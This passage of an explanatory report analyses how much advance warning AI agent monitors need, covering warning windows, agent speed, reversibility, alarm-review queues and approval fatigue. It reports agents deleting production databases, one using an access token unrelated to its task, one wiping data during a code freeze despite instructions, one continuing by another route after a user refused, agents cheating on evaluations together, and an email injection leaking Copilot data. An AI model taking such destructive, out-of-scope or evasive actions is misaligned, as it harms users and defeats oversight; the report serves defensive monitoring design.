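# How much advance warning an AI safety monitor needs

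## What lead time is and when an alarm comes too late

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent moving a company's customer records to a new system will read files, write scripts, run them, check the results and carry on, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that deployments of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents also became more autonomous. Autonomy makes agents useful, but it also makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the main problems with agents.

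A monitor is a system, often a second AI model, that watches an agent and raises an alarm when it finds signs of harm. The alarm alerts an on-call engineer or a program that can halt the agent, but it stops nothing until one of them acts. Chemical plants and refineries have long treated alarms this way. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), an international standard, describes the main function of an alarm system as notifying operators of abnormal conditions and supporting their response.

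Lead time is the time from a monitor's alarm to the last moment at which someone can still prevent the harm. A monitor can be right and still be useless if its alarm leaves no lead time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical detectors that are both 90% accurate. One flags a rogue agent at step 4 of 20, early enough to prevent 80% of the harmful actions that would have followed. The other flags it at the last step, when there is nothing left to stop. A benchmark that measures only whether a detector catches the agent would give both the same score, even though only the first gives any lead time.

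### The timeline and the basic condition

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear old files out of its cloud storage. At 14:00 the agent opens a list of administrator passwords that it doesn't need for the task. This is the first visible sign, the earliest point at which the available record shows that harm may be coming. The monitor raises its alarm at 14:15. At 14:40 the agent sends the command that erases the company's only backups. Halting the agent before that command runs would save them, so the command is the last preventable step. The harm follows within seconds. After the alarm, the engineer on call reads through the agent's record, asks a manager for permission and cuts off the agent's access, which stops the agent at 14:45.

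| Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning window | From the first visible sign to the last preventable step | 40 minutes |
| Detection delay | From the first visible sign to the alarm | 15 minutes |
| Lead time | From the alarm to the last preventable step | 25 minutes |
| Response time | From the alarm until the agent has stopped, including delivery, human review, decision and execution | 30 minutes |

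The alarm cuts the warning window in two, which gives an identity:

warning window = detection delay + lead time

An alarm prevents the harm only if the people or programs that receive it can finish their work in the time it leaves them:

lead time ≥ response time

Putting the two together gives the form that is most useful in design:

detection delay + response time ≤ warning window

In the example, the left side is 15 + 30 = 45 minutes and the right side is 40. The five-minute difference means the backups are lost, even though the alarm was correct and the engineer did nothing wrong.

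The deadline for the alarm is therefore earlier than the last preventable step. With a response time of 30 minutes, the alarm had to come by 14:10. Security planning for nuclear sites uses the same idea. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines the "critical detection point" as the last sensor on an intruder's path at which the guards still need less time to arrive than the intruder needs to finish. Only detection up to that point counts towards the probability of interrupting the intruder, however well the later sensors work. If the response time is longer than the whole warning window, there is no such point, and improving the monitor alone will not prevent the harm.

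*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in records of unsafe agent runs: the first step at which the risk is observable, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. The first and third are the two ends of the window, so an alarm can come after the violation and still be in time. In the example, the agent might break company rules at 14:05, when it first logs in with a password it should not have, but the backups are safe for another 35 minutes. These points are measured in steps and an engineer's response in minutes, so anyone using them with a human in the loop has to know how long the agent's steps take.

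A warning window is also specific to one harm. If the agent had posted the passwords on a public website at 14:05, the window for that leak would have been five minutes long, and the alarm at 14:15 would have had a lead time of minus ten minutes. So the designer has to name the harm before measuring the window or the lead time.

Other fields start and stop the clock at different points, so their figures need some care. *Operator Response Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines the phrase as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required. This matches lead time as used here, because it is the time available rather than the time taken. The IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, counts the assessment of an alarm as part of detection in its guidance on protecting nuclear sites. Here, human review is part of the response,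 since it happens after the alarm and uses up lead time.

### Three ways to find five minutes

The condition has three terms, so a designer can detect sooner, respond faster, or postpone the irreversible step. A minute gained from any of the three counts equally toward meeting the condition, but the effort required and the time available to gain differ a good deal.

Detecting sooner would move the alarm in the example from 14:15 to 14:10, and one way to do that is to act on weaker evidence. *Diviner* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates faults in large computing infrastructure. Its developers began to start it on early symptoms, before these were serious enough to open an incident for human responders. In matched incidents, the early start produced output sooner in 95% of cases, by a median of roughly half an hour. Half an hour would be ample in the example, but weaker evidence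 generally brings more false alarms, meaning alarms on runs that would have done no harm. There may also be little detection delay left to remove. In the tests in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), even the slowest AI model took under two minutes to analyse five minutes of security logs, while human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time. A faster model would save a team in that position no more than a minute or two.

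Speeding up the response usually saves more time than speeding up detection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, gives the usual order of intervention as detect, understand, decide, intervene, but notes that this order isn't compulsory, since automated limits and precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning before anyone understands it. For agents, the natural tool is a pause that the reviewer can lift after judging the alarm. Suppose the alarm at 14:15 triggers a pause that takes effect within a minute. The engineer still needs half an hour to work out what happened, but the agent is idle during the review, so the response time drops from 30 minutes to one.

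Postponing the irreversible step lengthens the window itself. If the cloud storage keeps erased backups for a day, the command at 14:40 no longer destroys anything permanently. The last preventable step moves to the following afternoon, and the company can use a rollback, which restores data, code or a model to an earlier state. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar choice in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using a fictional robotics company with a coding agent that works on its product. Holding the agent's code until someone has checked it postpones the step that matters, the merge into the product, whereas taking the agent out of service after its code has hurt someone is too late to prevent the injury.

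Nuclear security also uses delay, which the IAEA names as one of the three functions of a protection system, alongside detection and response. A hold adds lead time only if it comes after the point at which the monitor can raise its alarm. If the agent is held before it has done anything suspicious, the monitor has nothing to detect, and the hold postpones the alarm as much as the harm.

Sometimes the only options are to delay the action or check it immediately before it runs. Felicia and colleagues cite a coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025 during what should have been a routine migration. Its actions looked harmless until the damage was done. If the first visible sign is the destructive command itself, the warning window is zero, and an engineer who is paged cannot respond in time. A monitor that inspects each command before it runs, and can block it,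 still satisfies the condition. The agent cannot proceed during the check, so the monitor's detection delay and response time also count as zero.

### Why averages mislead

The warning window, the detection delay and the response time all vary from one run to the next, so a chain that is fast enough on average can still fail often. For example, a team might respond in 10 minutes by day and 50 by night, with equally many alarms in each. Its average response time is 30 minutes. If every alarm leaves a lead time of 35 minutes, the team is fast enough on average but responds too late to every night-time alarm.

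*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a mathematical version. Prevention requires that the time to detect plus the time to mitigate be less than the time to harm. Let the time to harm and the time to detection be random, independent and exponentially distributed, with rates α and γ (so the averages are 1/α and 1/γ), and let the response take a fixed time m. Then

P(prevention) = γ / (α + γ) × e^(−αm)

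The fraction is the chance that detection comes before harm. The exponential term is the chance that harm does not then occur for a further time m. If harm takes an average of 50 seconds and detection an average of 10, and the response takes 30, the formula gives a 46% chance of preventing the harm, even though the averages leave ten seconds to spare.

In this model, instant detection raises the chance only to 55%, whereas an instant response raises it to 83%. The instant response helps more because responding takes longer than detecting, so there is more time to save. Taking five seconds off either one brings the chance to about 50%. Doubling the average time to harm, with detection and response unchanged, raises it to 67%.

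The rates are illustrative assumptions, and the exponential distribution is pessimistic for the defender because it makes harm as likely in the first second as in any later one. An agent that needs several steps to do damage would probably leave the defender a better chance than 46%. The formula also assumes that the time to harm and the time to detection are independent. If the quickest harms also take longest to detect, the true chance is lower than the formula gives.

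Measured times also have long tails. Diviner reached a final conclusion about a fault in about 15 minutes at the median and 24 minutes at the 95th percentile. In the example, the alarm left 25 minutes, so the engineer would have ten minutes to decide and cut off access after a median investigation, but a minute or less in the slowest twentieth of cases. Planners who used the median would overlook the runs in which the alarm fails. The simpler of two calculation tools in the Sandia text avoids this by using a response time from the guards' response plans that they can reliably meet. The fuller tool lets delays and response times vary around a mean.

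A monitor's timely detection rate is the share of harmful runs in which its alarm leaves enough lead time to prevent the harm. This rate can never exceed the share of harmful runs that the monitor detects, and it may be far lower. It also depends on how quickly the company responds, so the same monitor will have a higher rate at a company with an automatic pause than at one where an engineer has to wake a manager.

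### What a late alarm can still do

Felicia and colleagues describe a flag at the final step as having only forensic value. That is fair for a run that has ended, but many harms continue after it is too late to prevent their first part. A late alarm can then still help the company limit the damage, recover from it, or learn something for next time. These goals have different deadlines from prevention.

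Limiting harm means stopping it from growing. When the engineer halts the agent at 14:45, the backups are lost, but the agent may not yet have reached the live customer database. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that stopping the source once effects have spread may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place. How much harm a late alarm prevents depends on how quickly the harm accumulates. An agent that copies out customer records one at a time does damage in proportion to how long it runs, so stopping it even a minute earlier reduces the damage. If it publishes a single password, most of the damage comes at once.

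Recovery, or repairing harm already done, depends less on when the alarm comes than on whether a clean copy exists and whether anyone can tell which actions to undo. In the robotics case, Barrett and colleagues note that the company can still trace and quarantine the suspect code after late detection. Some harms cannot be undone. Once strangers have downloaded a file, the company can only make it less useful to them, for instance by changing the passwords it contained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the capacity to absorb and recover from shocks as a necessary part of managing AI risk, because preventive measures will sometimes fail.

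Learning has the loosest deadline. *AIR* (2026), an incident-response system for agents, first checks whether an incident has occurred, then contains it and repairs the effects, and afterwards writes a new guardrail rule based on what happened. Writing the rule can be worthwhile long after the run is over, if the record has survived. In conventional computer security, detecting or containing a breach often takes days or months, so an alarm an hour after the damage may be early by that field's standards, but it still counts as a miss in the timely detection rate.

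## How fast AI agents act and how soon harm becomes irreversible

The warning window limits how long detection and response can take together, so a designer must estimate it before choosing a monitor. The window varies enormously between harms. An agent can delete a database with one command, but a flaw it plants in unreleased code hurts nobody until someone runs that code.

### Estimating the window

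When the harm comes from a single decisive action, three numbers give a rough estimate:

warning window ≈ n × t + h

Here n is the number of steps from the first visible sign to the decisive action, t is the time the agent takes per step, and h is how long someone can still reverse the action. If an agent takes six steps after the first sign, at five seconds each, and the storage provider keeps deleted data for an hour, the window is an hour and 30 seconds, almost all of it from h.

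A designer can find n by working backwards through records of real or simulated runs. Gu and colleagues label unsafe runs this way. They place the harm at the first action that irreversibly changes something outside the agent or otherwise does the damage, and they count an irreversible attempt even if it fails. If nothing the agent did earlier pointed to the violation, the violation itself is the first sign. If that violation is also the irreversible action, n is zero and the window is only as long as h.

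Those labels cover only the agent's own actions, but warning signs can sometimes appear earlier. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) traces 82 of 199 agent incidents to instructions from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email. A monitor that reads the same text can find the instruction before the agent acts on it.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) suggests how large n can be. In 60 runs by coding agents, it located the step that contributed most to the failure and the later point from which the agent could no longer succeed. The median gap was 19 steps, and in a quarter of runs it was 38 or more. But nine runs failed only at the last step, and 24 showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit. These were failed tasks, not harmful ones, so the median is at best a rough guide to how long an agent's mistake can stay correctable.

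Some harms build up over many actions, with no single decisive one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that kept acting while people were trying to stop them. Each extra cycle sent out people and equipment, and stopping the agents later did not recall them. For such harms, the designer has to estimate how much damage can still be prevented at each moment.

### How fast agents work

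*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of agent speed. It covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. A step is one call to the AI model plus any tool calls that result, such as reading a file or running a command. A request runs from the user's instruction to the agent's final answer.

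| Measure | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model time per step | 4.9 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| Tool time per step | 0.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| Length of a request | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43.9 minutes |
| Tool calls per request | 2 | 10.8 | 113 |
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 101 | 1,438 |

At the median times, an agent takes about 12 steps a minute. Over the whole trace, the agents made only 2.6 tool calls a minute (432,510 calls in 2,783 hours of working time). Slow tool calls explain most of the difference. Calls longer than a minute were 4% of the total but took 85% of all tool time.

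Nineteen steps take about a minute and a half at the median pace and nine minutes at the mean. The median is safer for planning because a slow tool won't necessarily delay the harmful command.

One request in a hundred ran for more than 44 minutes without reaching a final answer, though the developer may have been watching. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the AI company Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions in which its models used tools. A person appeared to be involved in about 73% of tool calls, leaving roughly a quarter with no apparent human involvement.

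Speeds also differ by type of agent. In one task from *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an agent that operates a computer through its screen needed over 40 minutes for 50 steps, or about 48 seconds a step. The coding agents averaged 28 seconds a step. A designer should therefore time the agent that the monitor will watch, and time it again whenever its model changes.

### Why one command can do unlimited damage

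The number of actions an agent takes per minute is a poor measure of how much damage it can do, because the effect of a command depends on its target. The software company Docker describes a routine cleanup in which Claude Code ran one command to delete three project folders. The command also included the path "~/", the user's home directory. Within seconds the developer had lost years of project files, family photos and the system's store of passwords.

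A single command can also start a program that works far faster than the agent. A script that deletes files in a loop counts as one tool call whether it deletes ten files or 50,000. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), some calls handed work to a second agent that ran for nearly a minute, so counting only the first agent's calls would miss most of the activity.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports 1,579 test trials in which agents lost data. In 839 of them (53%), the agent removed every object in the test database. A monitor that relied on the scoring program's pattern for destructive statements would have missed 63 of the losses (4%), because no successful command in those trials matched the pattern. Nearly all of those 63 losses came from ordinary write commands or from commands that affected the whole server.

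Anthropic's analysis, as Latent Space reports it, found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If that rate held for the developers in *TraceLab*, about a fifth of sessions with the median 25 tool calls would contain an irreversible one. Most irreversible calls would be harmless, such as sending an ordinary email. A monitor that recognises the few dangerous calls is therefore more useful than one that counts calls.

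### Deletions, trades and bookings: seconds

Data loss is the most common harm in public records of agent incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* counts it in 32 of 72 real-world cases, compared with ten cases of data disclosure and ten of containment breaches. These records probably overstate the share of deletions, since owners notice a missing database sooner than a copied one.

The best-documented case happened at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates it to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch, found an access token for the cloud host Railway on the developer's machine, and used it to delete the production database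 with a single request. Jer Crane, the founder, complains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway's interface required no confirmation.

The first visible sign was probably the agent's use of a token unrelated to its task. That came before the deletion, so the window for intervening may have been somewhat longer than the nine seconds in Crane's account. At the speeds in *TraceLab*, it would still have been only seconds or a few minutes. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but too late to stop a nine-second deletion.

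The loss at first appeared larger than it was. Crane wrote that the deletion had taken the backups with it and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could restore the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company got its data back two days after the incident. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps copies at another site. Although the data was recovered, no alarm raised after the command could have prevented the 30-hour outage.

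The second case rests on one developer's account, a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of a project. The agent found that the existing script could not do this and wrote its own to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there.

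If the account is accurate, the danger could have been detected before the script ran. The junctions were already on the disk, so a trial run that only listed the files to delete would have shown paths in the live project. Once the script started, it deleted about 540 files a second, counting the old copy. If the pace was even, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of the live files, and stopping it after a minute would have saved about 40%. The agent warned the developer only after the script had finished. The deletion also damaged the local history in Git, the version control system, and there was no current copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes that history as unrecoverable.

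The third case probably did not involve an AI agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its sources said that the production company had let the agent into its server and that hundreds of days of work were gone (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, denied this, and its investigation found human error and no involvement of AI (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survives, but the backup had failed, so the producers have to edit the season again and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. The case provides no evidence about agent speed, but it shows that a backup can fail long before anyone needs it. A test restore would probably have revealed the failure.

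Some deletions take minutes. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google forum, the user Saw_Moe quotes an agent's admission that its delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but large deletions on slow disks can certainly take that long, and someone who interrupts one may save part of the data.

Trades and bookings can be just as quick, and a backup does not help because the effects fall on other people. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports a real case in which an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it could not restore the person's place.

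### Copied data and credentials: minutes to hours

The time available to stop an agent from copying data depends mainly on how much data there is. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 500 gigabytes take a little over an hour to copy and five gigabytes take 40 seconds. A monitor that detects the transfer early can keep most of a large archive from being copied, but a small customer database may be copied in full before anyone has opened the alert.

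A single message can leak a password or access key. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. It puts secret leaks at 17% of the total and points out that nobody can unread a leaked credential. The owner can still prevent misuse by replacing the key before an outsider uses it. A stranger may take hours or days to use the key, but a program that searches for exposed keys could do so in seconds.

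A leak can also happen as part of ordinary work. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* mentions coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) includes a 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data without the user clicking on the malicious content. The registry classes this as a demonstrated exploit because nobody documented harm to a customer. The demonstration shows that a leak can happen within a single exchange with the assistant, which leaves a person no time to step in.

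### Intrusions and planted flaws: days to weeks

An intruder who wants to control a whole network has to find more machines, collect credentials and gain access to one system after another. Each move can leave a trace, so n is large and the window is often days long. The damage becomes much harder to undo once the intruder has accounts or keys that keep working after the original agent has stopped.

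Agents could make this window much shorter. An intrusion of 500 steps would take about 42 minutes at the median pace in *TraceLab* and about four hours at the mean pace. The estimate of days therefore holds only if the intruder spends most of the time waiting, for instance for an employee to log in or for a defence to lapse.

Several agents can also share the work. SC Media UK reported that 1,200 OpenAI agents cheated on evaluations together before the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If one agent would take 20 hours on average to cause a harm, 1,200 agents with the same small, independent chance of causing it in any minute would take one minute on average. In practice, agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, so the first alarm could concern many of them.

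Flaws in code that is not yet in use usually leave the most time. If a company releases its software every four weeks, a monitor has about four weeks to catch a flaw planted just after a release, and longer if customers are slow to install the update. But the flaw looks like ordinary code, so finding it can easily take that long. The time available also depends on the release process. Railway (2026) offers automatic deployment for services connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. When this is switched on, a change can go live within minutes of being merged.

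Damage to code can also build up within a working day. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) cites an eight-hour session in which a coding assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. Someone who checked after the first hour could have prevented much of the later damage.

### How backups, deletion delays and permissions move the last preventable step

Whether a deletion can be undone may depend on how it is requested. Until April 2026, a customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume through the API and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab reports that Railway extended the 48-hour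 delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. If the agent sent the same command today, the deletion could be undone for 48 hours.

A deletion delay works only if the agent cannot cut it short. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, although users can empty it immediately. If an agent has permission to empty the trash, the delay may last only seconds. The owner also has to notice the deletion before the delay ends, which is likely for a production database but much less likely for an archive that nobody opens.

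Backups extend the window for as long as a clean copy survives. The copy has to be recent, and the owner has to know that it can be restored. It also has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the Git history in the September case. Overwritten files are a particular problem because the backup system may copy the damaged version. If it keeps copies for seven days and nobody notices the damage until the eighth, the last clean copy is gone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found overwriting in 44% of its cases and deletion in 39%. Among the cases where reports indicated whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data.

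Permissions can block the harmful action or force the agent to take extra steps first, and each extra step gives the monitor another chance to notice. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. A token limited to the staging environment would not have given access to the production database.

*The Agent Incident Registry* records that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The instructions did not restrict what the agent could do, but they would have made a monitor's job easier, because any attempt to write to the database during the freeze violated them.

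### Harms by time scale

The deletion times below come from reported incidents. The other time windows are estimates based on how each harm unfolds, and a designer should replace them with measurements from the system being monitored.

| Harm | Typical window | Shortest known window | What makes it irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database with no deletion delay | Seconds | 9 seconds (PocketOS), or zero if the command is the first sign | No separate, working backup |
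| Deleting many files with a script | Seconds to minutes | 103 seconds (alleged) | The only copy or its version history is gone |
| Deleting data with a deletion delay | The length of the delay, such as 48 hours or 30 days | Seconds, if the agent can bypass the delay | The delay runs out or someone empties the trash |
| Trades, payments and bookings | Seconds | One action | Other people have already acted on the result |
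| Leaking a credential | Seconds until the leak, then minutes to hours until misuse | One message | Nobody can unread it, and an outsider may use it before the owner replaces it |
| Copying out a large dataset | Minutes to hours | No timed case; 40 seconds for 5 gigabytes at one gigabit per second | Outsiders hold a copy |
| A spreading intrusion | Days | No timed case; about 42 minutes for 500 steps at the median pace | The intruder has access that outlasts the agent |
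| A flaw in code not yet in use | Weeks | No timed case; minutes with automatic deployment | The code runs and causes harm |

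## How long people take to review an alarm

In security and engineering teams, a person typically takes 10 to 20 minutes to judge an alarm if they can start at once, and sometimes hours if other alarms are waiting. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so for harms that fast, review only helps if something else has already paused the agent. For slower harms, such as a spreading intrusion, a person can judge the alarm in time if the queue is short and they are paying attention.

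### The five stages of review

Review starts with delivery of the alarm to the right person, followed by noticing, which ends when that person starts work on it. The reviewer then gathers context, such as the agent's task and whose data it touched. Finally, the reviewer judges whether the alarm is true and decides what to do, for instance stop the agent or lift a pause.

The best timings come from security operations centres, where analysts investigate signs of intrusion, and from on-call engineers, who respond when a service breaks. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, timed 108 alerts that analysts at a large university handled with the help of an AI assistant. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, surveyed ten practitioners at a large internet company. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) gives an older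 estimate for alerts that go on to a senior analyst. The most detailed figures on delivery and noticing come from incident.io, which sells incident-management software and analysed more than 100,000 incidents for *What does good incident management look like?*

| What the clock covers | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to first message from a person | 4 to 5 minutes (median) | Records, incident.io |
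| Alarm to confirmation that the incident is real | 13 to 20 minutes (median) | Records, incident.io |
| Opening an alert to closing it, with an AI assistant | 11.5 minutes (median); 7 to 28 for the middle half | Records, Banstola and colleagues |
| Handling an ordinary alert by hand | 8 to 20 minutes | Analysts' estimates, Banstola and colleagues |
| Investigating a severe alert | 10 to 20 minutes | Practitioners' estimates, Li and colleagues |
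| Work by a senior analyst | Up to 2 hours | Operators' estimates, *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* |

Delivery fails fairly often. In the incident.io data, the first person paged did not respond to about one page in six, so the alarm went to someone else. Alarms also go to the wrong team. *DeepTriage* (2020) reports that staff at cloud services reassigned nearly a third of the incidents raised by customers, many of them more than twice. A designer can avoid much of this by naming an owner for each agent's alarms in advance.

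Once someone starts reviewing an alarm, gathering context takes most of the time. Two researchers in the university study worked regular shifts as analysts. They spent much of each shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction judging alerts. A monitor can save the reviewer much of this work by sending the user's instructions, the suspicious command and a note on whether the command is reversible. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, which automatic alerts often link to.

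Reviewers can stop the agent before they write up the alarm. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, assumes that analysts spend 20% of their effort on triage, 50% on analysis and 30% on documentation. The split is based on practitioners' experience, since there is no standard way to measure it. If it is roughly right, writing the report afterwards shortens a ten-minute review by three minutes.

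There is little data on how long the decision itself takes. In the incident.io data, teams typically took five to six minutes just to put someone in charge. Often the decision is to do nothing. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 severe incidents in an AI service at Microsoft. In 48% of them, engineers only watched, but the incident still took up their time. Decisions probably take longest when the reviewer needs someone else's permission, like the engineer in the cloud storage example who had to ask a manager. Giving reviewers the authority to pause an agent removes that step.

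### How queues lengthen review

A reviewer who is busy with one alarm cannot start on the next, and the wait can easily exceed the review itself. Suppose one reviewer clears 6 alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes on average. If 3 arrive an hour, the average alarm takes 20 minutes, including the wait. With 5 an hour it takes an hour, and with 5.7 it takes over three hours. The formula is

average time from alarm to finished review = 1 / (μ − λ)

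where μ is the number of alarms the reviewer can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive. At 5.7 arrivals, this gives 1/0.3, or 3.3 hours.

The formula describes an M/M/1 queue. *Mathematical Model for the Optimal Utilization Percentile in M/M/1 Systems* (2011) sets out its assumptions: alarms arrive at random, review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and one reviewer handles one alarm at a time. Alarms must also arrive more slowly, on average, than the reviewer can handle them, and the queue must have run long enough for the average wait to stabilize. Even when alarms arrive at half the rate the reviewer can handle, some have to wait because random arrivals sometimes bunch together.

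If the reviewer reviews alarms in the order they arrive, a share e^(−(μ−λ)t) of them will take longer than t hours. The last column below uses the 25 minutes of lead time from the cloud storage example.

| Alarms per hour | Average time | Time within which 95% are finished | Share finished within 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 71% |
| 5 | 1 hour | 3 hours | 34% |
| 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours | 12% |

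False alarms delay the response to true ones because the reviewer has to read an alarm to tell whether it is true. Suppose 5 alarms arrive an hour and one in ten is true. Responding to a true alarm takes an hour on average, including the wait, and most of that hour is spent waiting behind false alarms. If a better monitor removes 2 of the 4.5 false alarms an hour, the average drops to 20 minutes, even though the reviewer works at the same speed. False alarms can be even more common than in this example. The typical small company in the incident.io data had 11 alerts for every incident it accepted as real, and larger companies had 25 to 34.

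Managers have a reason to run close to capacity, since spare capacity means idle analysts. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) describes this as customary at the security centre it models. Analysts there spend 80% of their effort on alerts, which is just enough to keep up, and can switch the other 20% to alerts in busy periods. If 80% effort clears 6 alarms an hour, full effort clears 7.5. With 5.7 arriving an hour, switching to full effort cuts the average time from 3 hours 20 minutes to 33 minutes. Adding a second reviewer who shares the same queue also cuts the average, from an hour to about 12 minutes when 5 alarms arrive an hour.

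Alarms about agents may fit the model badly because one faulty update can make many agents misbehave at once, and such bursts cause longer waits than the formula gives. Sorting the queue can shorten the wait for the most urgent alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys systems that rank alerts so that analysts investigate the most valuable ones first. For agents, the ranking should also reflect how soon the harm becomes irreversible, so an alarm with five minutes left to prevent harm should usually go ahead of a more serious one with a day left.

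### Approving agent actions one at a time

Many agents ask the user to approve each risky action before it runs. The action waits for the answer, so even a slow review comes in time. But people who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also tested attention directly, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

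Developers guarding their own files may do better than that, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with its own product. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which the agent sometimes tried to go beyond its task. Participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, depending on how the experiment handled permissions. Even 40% is too high if the approval prompt is the only safeguard.

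Part of the problem is that the prompts show too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the harm. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, some of which are also among the 31.

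One alternative is to ask users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they are worried about safety, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. However, in simulations that assumed growing fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

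Many users stop reviewing altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users allow more autonomy as they gain experience. This could reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Refusing can also be frustrating. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way.

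The decline may also continue over months of use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the mental skills that oversight requires. If so, a reviewer who does well in the first week may need retesting later.

### Nights and weekends

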